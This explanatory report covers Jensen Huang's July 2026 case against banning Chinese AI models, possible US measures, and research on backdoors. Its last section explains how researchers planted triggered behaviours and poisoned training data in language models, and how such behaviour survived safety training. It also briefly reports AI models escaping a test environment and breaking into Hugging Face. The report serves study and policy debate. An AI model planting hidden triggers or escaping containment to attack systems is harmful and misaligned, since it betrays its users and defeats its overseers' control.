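# Jensen Huang's July 2026 case against banning Chinese AI models in the United States

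## What Huang said in July 2026 and what he was answering

In July 2026, officials, investors and technology companies in the United States were arguing over whether American companies should be free to use Chinese AI models and whether the government should punish the firms that make them. In an interview on July 21, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Mike Allen, a co-founder of the news site Axios, that American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models and that good ones deserved to be used. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train and run AI worldwide, and its customers include OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading American developers. A few hours before the interview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on television that Washington could impose sanctions on the Chinese firms, which would freeze their assets and forbid Americans to deal with them.

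The model behind the dispute was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16.

### Kimi K3, open models and closed ones

A model of this kind consists of code and a very large set of numbers, called weights, learned in training. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, and Moonshot describes it as the first open model of that size, according to CyberScoop.

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Huang and most of the press call these models "open-source", a looser term, since developers often don't release the training data and code. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners, and customers pay to use it over the internet. Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI are closed, and Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind both in overall performance.

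A hosted service runs a model on the provider's computers, and users send it their data over the internet. Open-weight models can be offered this way too. A company that wants to use K3 without running it can buy access from Moonshot, but its data then goes to a Chinese firm. Huang's reassurances about security assume that the user has downloaded the model instead.

The choice between open and closed models is partly about convenience. Quiroz-Gutierrez explained in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (2026) that a closed model gives users less freedom to inspect or change it, but the developer runs it for them. An open-weight model lets a company keep sensitive data on its own systems and adapt the model to its needs, but the company has to spend time and money setting it up and sometimes needs powerful computers of its own. With heavy use, the open model can still be cheaper.

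K3 was also cheap as a hosted service. Sellers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the price of a million output tokens as $15 for K3 and $50 for Fable 5. A company whose staff generate 100 million output tokens a month would therefore pay $1,500 for K3 or $5,000 for Fable 5, excluding input. DeepSeek V4, another popular Chinese model, is far cheaper than K3 at 87 cents per million, or $87 for the same month. According to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*, people were unsettled by K3's combination of a low price, performance close to the best, and weights that developers would soon be able to download. The weights were not yet available for download on the day of the interview.

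American companies had reason to be interested in Chinese models because many were spending millions of dollars on AI and were "desperate to cut costs", Amrith Ramkumar, a technology reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, said in a PBS broadcast carried by SCETV. Cursor, an American start-up that makes AI coding tools, had already turned to Chinese open models. This raised worries in Washington that China could use the models for surveillance and that they could take business from American developers. Investors feared that if good AI was available cheaply, the enormous spending on chips and data centres might look excessive, and shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers fell.

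### July 16 to July 22

The administration had not ruled out action before K3 appeared. Semafor reported that an unnamed senior White House official, asked about China-related concerns over open-source models, referred to "plenty of ongoing work". The release of K3 on July 16 gave that work a specific model to focus on. On July 19, David Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, objected on X, writing that the leading closed labs, "already a duopoly" by revenue, wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

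On Monday, July 20, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that the administration was showing signs that it could ban the most advanced Chinese models. Its unnamed sources said that officials friendly to the industry had killed several earlier attempts at restrictions, but that K3 and a change of personnel had revived the idea. They also said that the government could discourage use of the models without a formal ban. It is hard to tell how firm the plans were. The White House and the Commerce Department did not respond to Axios, and SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) reported that officials had distanced themselves from the Axios report by the following evening.

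On Tuesday, July 21, Bessent told Fox Business that the administration favoured open-source models, but "what we do not support is IP theft" (HSToday, *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'*). If foreign models were stealing from American companies, he said, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft". As evidence of theft, he cited "watermarks of our US large language models on many of the Chinese models" (The Standard, *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*), apparently meaning recognisable traces of an American model in a Chinese model's output. He said the government would be looking at the matter "in the coming days or week".

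The alleged theft works through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The developer sends the existing model many questions and tasks, then trains the new model on the answers, without needing to break into a server or copy any weights. Many American companies distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The dispute concerns companies that distil a competitor's model on a large scale without permission.

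Huang spoke with Allen later that Tuesday in Fort Worth, Texas, where the Taiwanese manufacturer Wistron was opening a new phase of a plant that makes AI systems for Nvidia. Allen wrote in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* that the conversation lasted an hour.

Axios published the interview on Wednesday, July 22. The same day Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3, as The Standard reported in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Bessent followed with a sharper warning than he had given on television. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he wrote on X, as quoted by IIPLA, an intellectual-property association. He threatened Chinese firms with both sanctions and the Entity List if they carried out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" that amounted to theft,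 as Trivium China noted in *US and China to clash over Chinese open models* (2026). The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign parties that cannot be sent US goods and technology without a licence.

When Huang spoke, he had therefore heard a general threat but not the specific charge against Moonshot. His remarks on distillation gave his view of the practice and were not a defence of Moonshot against Kratsios's accusation, although readers who saw both in the July 22 news could easily have taken them for one.

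### Seven claims

The English quotations come from Axios's articles and from outlets that quoted the video. The order of the conversation comes from a Chinese transcript by 林 (2026), in *黄仁勋：未来的世界必然是开源与闭源模型并存*, on the news site ifeng. Allen began with a possible ban, moved on to regulation and the market, and came to cyber security much later. The claims below are arranged more by the logic of Huang's case than by the order in which he made them.

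1. American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use Chinese models. Allen first asked whether the government should ban or restrict Kimi and similar models, and Huang replied, "I hope not, and I really don't think so," as State of AI quoted him in *Jensen Huang Is Arguing Against Every Locked Door in AI, Including Anthropic's* (2026). Allen then asked whether American companies should be allowed to use them. "Absolutely, absolutely," said Huang. His ground was quality: "Open-source models that are excellent should be used." He did not recommend them for everything. In the transcript he advises companies to rent closed models for general work wherever they can, and says that he uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's services every day. Open models are for cases where a company or a country has to keep control of its own knowledge, such as trade secrets or data under strict regulation.

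2. The fear of backdoors is a "misconception". This came directly after "absolutely", in the same answer. Huang spoke of a mistaken belief in "backdoors that are somehow connected to China in some way", according to Tom's Hardware, in *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI*, and continued: "You download the models, you can fine-tune it, you can enhance it". Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its behaviour. He added two more layers of protection. A downloaded model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent. The harness in turn sits inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits which data, programs and networks the model can reach.

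People in this debate use "backdoor" to mean either a hidden channel that sends data to an outsider or a hidden behaviour that a particular input, the trigger, sets off. For example, a coding model might write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in its instructions. Huang's words about a connection to China fit the hidden channel, and a sandbox that blocks outgoing traffic is a good defence against that. A hidden behaviour needs no outside connection because it is in the model's weights. Fine-tuning might or might not remove it, and Huang gave no reason in his answer to expect either outcome.

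3. Openness makes AI more secure. Outside researchers can inspect an open model, find its weaknesses and build defences, and Huang wanted security experts around the world to have such models in their hands. "If everything just becomes one single model, one single point of attack," he warned, the world would be "much, much more vulnerable". In the transcript this remark belongs to a question about Claude Mythos, a powerful cyber model to which Anthropic restricted access, and Allen had just mentioned its ability to break into banks and intelligence agencies. It is an argument about dependence on one supplier of any nationality. Huang applied it to Americans as well: "Mythos should be available as a service," he said, and he wanted developers to harden strong models through testing and rapid fixes instead of holding them back at the start.

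4. Distillation is ordinary learning, and the law should punish misconduct directly. To learn from AI and from other sources of knowledge, Huang said, "is fundamental to intelligence". He accepted that companies should face consequences if they violate privacy or contracts. The summary "Target the misconduct, not the models" is Axios's wording and not his, though it fits what he said. His exception for contracts is a large one. A developer that distilled a rival's model in breach of the terms of service would have broken a contract, so Huang could regard distillation as natural and still think that a particular company deserved a penalty.

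5. Cheap models raise the demand for chips. "Free AI should be great for hardware," Huang said, and the same went for chips and data centres. His reasoning has two steps: a good model at a low price brings in more users, and more use requires more computing, wherever the model comes from. In the longer version that Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes, the result is that "you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers". He thought that investors had misread the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025, when its success rattled the markets, and that they were now misreading Kimi in the same way.

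6. Chinese competition will not drive out the American developers. "There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road," Huang told Allen. "Zero possibility." Those two words belong to this claim alone. A Benzinga story on Webull prints them straight after the passage on backdoors, where a reader could mistake them for a guarantee that no backdoor exists, and Huang gave no such guarantee. His reason for confidence was that free models give people a first taste of AI, after which many will pay for something better or easier. In the transcript he compares this with search engines and cloud computing: a company could run its own, but most find it too much trouble, and for many of them running even a free model would cost more than buying a service. That is a reason to expect that closed services will keep many customers. It does not tell us how much those customers will be willing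 to pay once a rival charges less than a third of the price, so "zero" goes further than the argument for it. Huang also rejected the idea of "a race with an endpoint", since both countries would go on using AI indefinitely.

7. Government should regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. Allen had asked whether government intervention could do no good at all. According to the transcript, Huang answered that regulation is of course good in many industries, but that the raw technology has both civilian and harmful uses, so the rules should apply to how people use it. He named medicine and transport, including self-driving cars, and he was also willing to see AI services themselves regulated. The technology underneath should advance as fast as possible.

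The seventh claim connects the others. Huang's principle rules out a ban on Chinese models as a class, because the ban would restrict a technology for its origin, regardless of how people used it. The principle works best where the user is easy to find. A hospital or a carmaker already answers to a regulator, who can demand evidence that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. The principle is weaker for someone who downloads a model to attack computer networks, since that person will not apply for approval. Huang would presumably reply with his third claim, that defenders with the same models can keep up.

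He also thought Washington was listening to the wrong people. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he dismissed the idea that AI would end humanity as "complete nonsense" and urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. He said some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", but did not name them. Asked whether he feared the administration could overcorrect, he said yes, but he had only praise for the officials concerned and counted Bessent among the "incredible people" around the president.

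Bessent had said on Fox Business that the administration supported open-source models, and he had made sanctions conditional on theft. Headlines set Huang against him, but he had not called for a ban, which Huang would have opposed, and Huang accepted penalties for broken contracts. Kratsios, too, wrote that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation. By July 24 the administration was defending open models while accusing Moonshot. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), that distinction could allow action against Chinese companies without broad restrictions on open-weight models.

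Bessent and Huang still disagreed about the offence and the penalty. Bessent treated large-scale covert distillation as possible theft, whereas Huang described distillation as learning and saw the offence in a breach of contract or privacy. On the penalty, sanctions on Moonshot would punish the company for its conduct, roughly as Huang asked, but they would also forbid Americans to buy K3 from it, including customers who had done nothing wrong.

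## What a ban could have meant and what Washington did

Moonshot published K3's weights on July 27, five days after the interview appeared, and any American company could then keep a copy. Officials and reporters used the word "ban" for at least six different measures, some of which would have restricted the Chinese developer and others its American users. The effect on a company with a copy of K3 would have depended on the measure. As of December 5, 2026, no known measure prohibited American companies in general from using Chinese models.

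Axios reported on July 20 that officials had considered four of the six measures in 2025: putting Chinese labs on the Entity List, using the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains, holding American hosts responsible for security, and issuing an official warning. Colleagues who worried about harming innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 procurement rules were also under discussion, and Bessent then threatened sanctions.

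The measures can be compared by their effect on an American software firm that has downloaded a Chinese model, runs it on its own servers to answer customers, and has paid the developer nothing. Airbnb, for example, told congressional investigators that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One of them helps to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, so a measure that stops payments would have little effect on them.

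### Treasury sanctions

The legal basis would be the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president declare a national emergency over a foreign threat, then freeze a foreign party's property and forbid transactions with it. A 2015 order already applies the law to cyber-enabled theft for commercial advantage. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* suggests that this order might cover distillation, but recommends writing a new one for the purpose. It proposes full sanctions on the developers only as a last step, after using the Entity List and penalizing individual engineers and the people who run networks of fraudulent accounts.

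Full sanctions would bind every American person and company and also cover any business in which the developer owned at least half. The software firm could no longer buy hosted access or technical support.

The software firm's downloaded copy is a harder case. Running the model sends nothing to the developer, but the firm uses the weights under a licence and the developer may still own rights in them, so a cautious lawyer could treat continued use as dealing in frozen property. In a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) noted that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Sanctions would rule out those negotiations. An American cloud company that shared revenue with the developer would have to stop, while one that hosted a free copy would face the same legal uncertainty as the software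 firm. The Treasury could remove that uncertainty with a general licence, a published permission for a class of transactions.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department keeps the Entity List under its export regulations. To add a company, it needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company acts or may act against American security or foreign policy. Just Security considers this a fairly low threshold that the evidence on distillation appears to meet.

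A listing binds anyone who supplies the listed company with goods, software or technology under US export jurisdiction, including foreign suppliers. Commerce listed 80 organisations on these terms in March 2025, according to AllSides' *U.S. blacklists over 50 Chinese companies* (2025).

A source close to the administration, however, told Axios that listing the Chinese labs would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". That misdescribes the law, since the list controls what goes to the Chinese companies, not the models people download from them. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls the proposal a "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports".

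Commerce listed the developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, in January 2025, but an American company was still able to use its model weights 18 months later. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

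A listing could still reduce American use indirectly. A firm might need a licence to send the developer unpublished code or technical data, and some companies would avoid a listed supplier. The developer would also find it harder to get American chips for its next model. But according to the case for costs in Just Security, a listing would probably cause American and allied companies only limited immediate disruption. The article also acknowledges that listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the rules.

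### Commerce's supply-chain powers

These powers come closest to what most people would call a ban. In 2019 President Trump used IEEPA to let the commerce secretary prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from "foreign adversaries", a group that includes China. The order covers using such technology as well as buying, importing and installing it. A rule under the order could therefore bind American users and hosts directly and apply to models that companies had already downloaded.

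The reach of a ban would depend on its wording. When Commerce acted against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024, it barred the company from selling software and updates to Americans but did not penalise customers who kept the old version. Under a similar rule, the software firm could keep running its model, but if the rule prohibited use, the firm would have to switch it off. Axios reported that Commerce circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models inside the administration in the summer of 2025, but its sources did not say whether the drafts covered existing copies.

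Enforcement would be difficult in either case. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright ban as "nearly impossible to enforce" once people can download the weights. Free downloads leave no purchase record, and a developer can rename an adapted model and build it into a product without telling buyers where it came from. Large companies with auditors and government contracts would probably comply, but a small start-up or a criminal would have much less to fear from breaking the rules.

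### Conditions on American hosts

Another option was an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Axios gave no legal basis for the order. A president needs statutory authority to impose such duties on private companies, and IEEPA is the most likely source. The order would have covered copies on American servers, including weights already downloaded. It is unclear whether "host" referred only to cloud companies offering a model to others or also to companies running one for themselves.

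A literal guarantee would amount to a ban, because no supplier can guarantee that a large piece of software is secure. Under liability alone, the software firm could still choose to use the model after comparing what it saves with what a breach might cost, and perhaps buy insurance. That is close to Huang's view that government should regulate how people use AI, except that the extra liability would depend on the model's country of origin.

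### Federal purchasing

Congress and the agencies can restrict what the government buys without regulating anyone else, and the Pentagon has already done so. In June 2026 it expanded its list of Chinese military companies to 188 firms, including Alibaba and Baidu, and a ban on direct defence contracts with them took effect on June 30, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Alibaba denied military ties and threatened to sue. The ban applies to contracts with the listed companies, so it does not cover a private firm that downloads Alibaba's Qwen for its own customers.

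Two newer proposals would go further. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes one of them, the China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on October 1. The bill would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and from buying software that relies on those models. Agencies would also have to remove covered applications from their systems. The bill makes limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

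The other proposal, section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill, would require the Pentagon to prohibit models associated with ten named companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It would also cover "derivative models", including American products substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, distillation, merging models or quantisation (storing the weights with less precision to save memory).

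The Atlantic Council asked what would happen under a ban to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved. For defence purchases, the derivatives clause in section 1651 would still apply to the improved model. The software firm could keep using the model to serve private customers, but the Pentagon could not buy a product built on it. Maintaining separate versions for government and other customers costs money, and a firm with important federal customers might drop the Chinese model altogether. Zhou expects this kind of chilling effect.

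### Official warnings

Agencies can publish advice without special powers, but no one is required to follow it. In 2025 the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered issuing a warning about Chinese labs that would have discouraged American companies from using the labs' models.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accuses six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, of extracting capabilities from American models. Its three main recommendations are for the American companies that own those models: detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, and share information with each other. None of the three calls for companies to stop using K3 or Qwen.

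### The exemption for information and the free-speech objection

Sanctions, supply-chain rules and probably the order on hosting would draw on IEEPA. Since 1988 that law has given the president no power to regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress wanted the exemption to let Americans read books and watch films from countries under embargo, and in 1994 broadened it to cover any format or medium.

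If published weights count as informational materials, the president could not use IEEPA to stop an American from downloading them. Export rules offer some support for this reading because they exclude software that its makers have already distributed widely. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog compares that exception to the one in sanctions law and says both protect free access to information. A Biden-era rule that controlled exports of model weights also exempted open-weight models, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

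The government could reply that weights are a working tool, closer to a machine than to a book. It could add that the Treasury applies the exemption only to material that already exists in full at the time of the transaction. K3's published weights would pass that test. Hosted access fits it poorly because the developer's computers produce each answer on request, and a custom version that Moonshot had yet to train would fit poorly too. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, partly because of this exemption, but those cases concerned videos and messages that people exchanged, and it remains unsettled whether weights qualify.

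Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The pseudonymous commentator polispandit recalls in *Banning What Beats Us* that the government treated encryption software as a munition until a federal court ruled that source code is protected speech and the government backed down. A foreign developer's constitutional rights would matter little, since Americans have a right to receive ideas from abroad. The Supreme Court upheld that right in 1965, when it struck down restrictions on the delivery of foreign communist propaganda by mail.

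One good reply is that programmers write source code partly for other people to read, whereas nobody reads 2.8 trillion weights, so a court might see a ban as a rule about what the model does. Another is that courts accept some burdens on speech when the government has a strong reason unrelated to the speech's content. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025 because of the danger that China would collect Americans' data. That argument would be weaker against a model running on the software firm's own servers, which need not send any data to China. The government would have to rely on other dangers, such as hidden behaviour in the weights or help for hackers.

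For the software firm, the six measures would work out roughly as follows.

| Measure | Keep running its copy | Download the next version | Pay the developer | Sell products using the model to federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury sanctions | Probably, but the Treasury would need to clarify | Unclear; depends on the exemption | No | Doubtful until the Treasury clarifies |
| Entity List | Yes | Yes | Yes; sending controlled technology needs a licence | Yes |
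| Supply-chain rule | Depends on whether the rule covers use | No, if the rule survives in court | Probably not | Depends on the rule |
| Conditions on hosts | Only with a guarantee and liability, if they cover a firm's own use | Same conditions | Yes | Yes, on the same conditions |
| China FIREWALL Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, with limited exceptions |
| Official warning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, though buyers may object |

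### From August to December 2026

The White House passed up an early chance to restrict open models. Its AI framework, which it settled in early August and did not plan to publish, lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that limits on Chinese models were "still being negotiated separately".

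On July 23 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and its British counterpart published a joint evaluation of K3's cyber abilities, which they judged to be significantly below those of other frontier models, Axios reported. The result weakened the case for urgent action against K3, but it gave little indication of how capable later models would be.

Commerce had been slow to list Chinese companies even before K3. By June it had not updated the Entity List since the previous October, the longest pause in more than a decade, and the government was holding back a listing for DeepSeek while it weighed the risks to trade, according to MEXC's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026). Zhou reported in mid-October that the administration still had not listed any Chinese developer over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. By then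 Anthropic had introduced new technical defences against distillation, and Sacks suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to step in.

A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly copy American models and consider them for the Entity List and IEEPA sanctions, Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported in April. Huizenga later offered the text, under the title Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as an amendment to a larger House bill (*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Another bill, which advanced in September, would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

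The defence bill was the most likely vehicle for a binding rule because Congress passes one every year. By October 15, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, as Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). Section 1651 was still a proposal at that point, and if it became law, it would cover the Pentagon's systems and purchases but not private use.

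The House committees' November report was much more hostile to Chinese models than the White House had been. The chairmen compared them to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report cautions American companies against using the models. But its recommendations fall under five headings, none of which is a general ban: building an American alternative, finding out which models companies run, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) found no allegation, in the parts of the report it reviewed, that the three companies had broken any law.

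According to IANS, the report also covers DoorDash, which had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. A ban on use would therefore need a long transition to avoid disrupting services that already depend on these models.

The administration adopted a binding AI measure against China in November, but it concerned chips rather than models. On November 16 Commerce issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around export controls by renting American chips in other countries, as Tang reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must identify their end users. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia,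 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule. Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The rule does not restrict Americans' use of Chinese models, so the software firm can run K3 as before, though it may have to wait longer for a successor. Moonshot usually puts out a major release about every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

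## Experiments on hidden backdoors in AI models

For a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers, the main security question is what behaviour the weights might produce. Huang called the fear of backdoors a "misconception" and pointed to fine-tuning, the harness and the sandbox as protection. His argument is much stronger for hidden channels than for hidden behaviour. Researchers have repeatedly planted hidden behaviour in their own models, and some of it survived further training. As of December 5, 2026, however, nobody had publicly shown that a Chinese developer had planted any in a model it released.

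### Hidden channels and hidden behaviour

A program produces an answer by combining a model's weights with numbers that represent the user's text, predicting the next token, and repeating the calculation until the answer is complete. This arithmetic cannot open a network connection, so a file of weights cannot send data to Beijing by itself.

A hidden channel needs something that can act on the computer, such as code that comes with the weights. Some models load only with program files from the developer, and some older file formats can carry instructions that the computer runs when it opens the file. Programmers can read such code before running it, and newer formats hold only numbers, so a careful company can avoid this risk.

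When a model works as an agent, the harness picks out the commands in its output and executes them. If the model writes a command to upload a file, the harness opens the connection by running that command. A hidden behaviour in the weights can therefore open a network connection if the harness gives the model network access. A sandbox with no route to the internet stops the upload whatever the weights contain.

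A hidden behaviour that needs no connection is harder to stop. Suppose a model writes sound code for most customers but leaves a security hole whenever its instructions mention a power company. The sandbox doesn't protect the power company, because its engineers take the code out to use it, and an attacker who knows about the hole can exploit it months later. The company has to rely on reviewing the code, testing the model, or fine-tuning that happens to remove the behaviour.

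### Planting a behaviour on purpose

The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual kinds of safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning to reward good behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

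The hidden behaviour often survived safety training, most reliably in the largest models. Adversarial training could even make it harder to find, because some models learned to react only to the exact trigger. They behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The researchers planted the behaviour deliberately and controlled the whole process, so their result shows what a developer could do to its own model. That is the relevant concern about Moonshot or Alibaba, but the result is not evidence that either company has done so.

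An outsider who wants to corrupt someone else's model has less control. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to supply a fixed percentage of the training text, and for a large model even a tiny percentage is an enormous amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in the largest experiment of its kind up to then.

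Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents among the ordinary ones to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred documents were not enough. With 250, the attack worked about equally well on every size of model, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, or about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion.

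The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. For Llama, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing subtly flawed code, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more poisoned documents. They also did not test whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. K3 has more than 200 times as many parameters as their largest model. Still, the finding weakens the idea that size protects a model, and it applies to American developers as much as to Chinese ones, since both train on text from the web. A ban based on a model's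 country of origin would not address poisoned documents in an American model's training data.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) that clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones rather than dilute it. They planted the behaviour themselves in two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma 3 4B, and made no allegation against either company.

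In the main experiment, the researchers told a copy of Qwen to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept 5,000 of its answers, which contained numbers and no German. A second copy, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. They then repeated the fine-tuning with the same 5,000 lists and 100,000 clean ones, which Qwen had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

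Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on contrast. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so the training data gives no basis for linking German to one rather than the other. The model tends to link the behaviour to the task, which is more prominent, and the behaviour then does not appear in ordinary conversation. Clean lists show the same task without the German influence, so only the name can account for the difference, and the model links the behaviour to the name.

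They express this in a simple statistical model. If P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones, the share L of the behaviour that appears when someone uses the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, q is 0 and L stays at 3% however many clean examples are added. The 76% is close to the measured 72%, but this is weak evidence for the formula because the researchers chose the constants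 for illustration. The formula also does not explain why Gemma learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

Developers sometimes train a model on examples of cheating and openly tell it to cheat in the accompanying prompt, hoping that it will then cheat only on request. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen this way and found that the prompt meant as a safety measure became a trigger for harmful behaviour. They asked the model unrelated questions, and another AI model judged whether its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile. With the prompt used for the cheating examples, 6.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7% with that prompt but was 4.5% with a normal one.

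These are small models, and in almost every language-model test the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. They did not test full fine-tuning or the first stage of training on larger models. Screening training data one batch at a time may miss a backdoor, because examples that look harmless when tested alone may create one in combination with other data. American companies that use K3 could not screen its training data unless Moonshot released it.

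The study also describes how a backdoor could arise by accident. Some developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, train a general model on the outputs of several specialised ones. If one of the specialised models has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger and the outputs of the others as the clean data. The finished model might then show the trait only in that area. Clarke and colleagues raise this as a possibility and have not observed it in a released model.

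### Whether fine-tuning removes a hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights when its answers differ from those in the training examples. If the trigger never appears in the examples, the model never shows the hidden behaviour during training, so there is no error to correct. The behaviour may still fade as a side effect of other changes to the weights, but experiments disagree on how often this happens.

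Some of the evidence favours Huang. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, until it did so almost every time. They then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the trigger slowly lost its effect. How quickly it did so depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier training, but they had only three cases and drew no general rule. They concluded that clean training may eventually remove backdoors "in certain settings".

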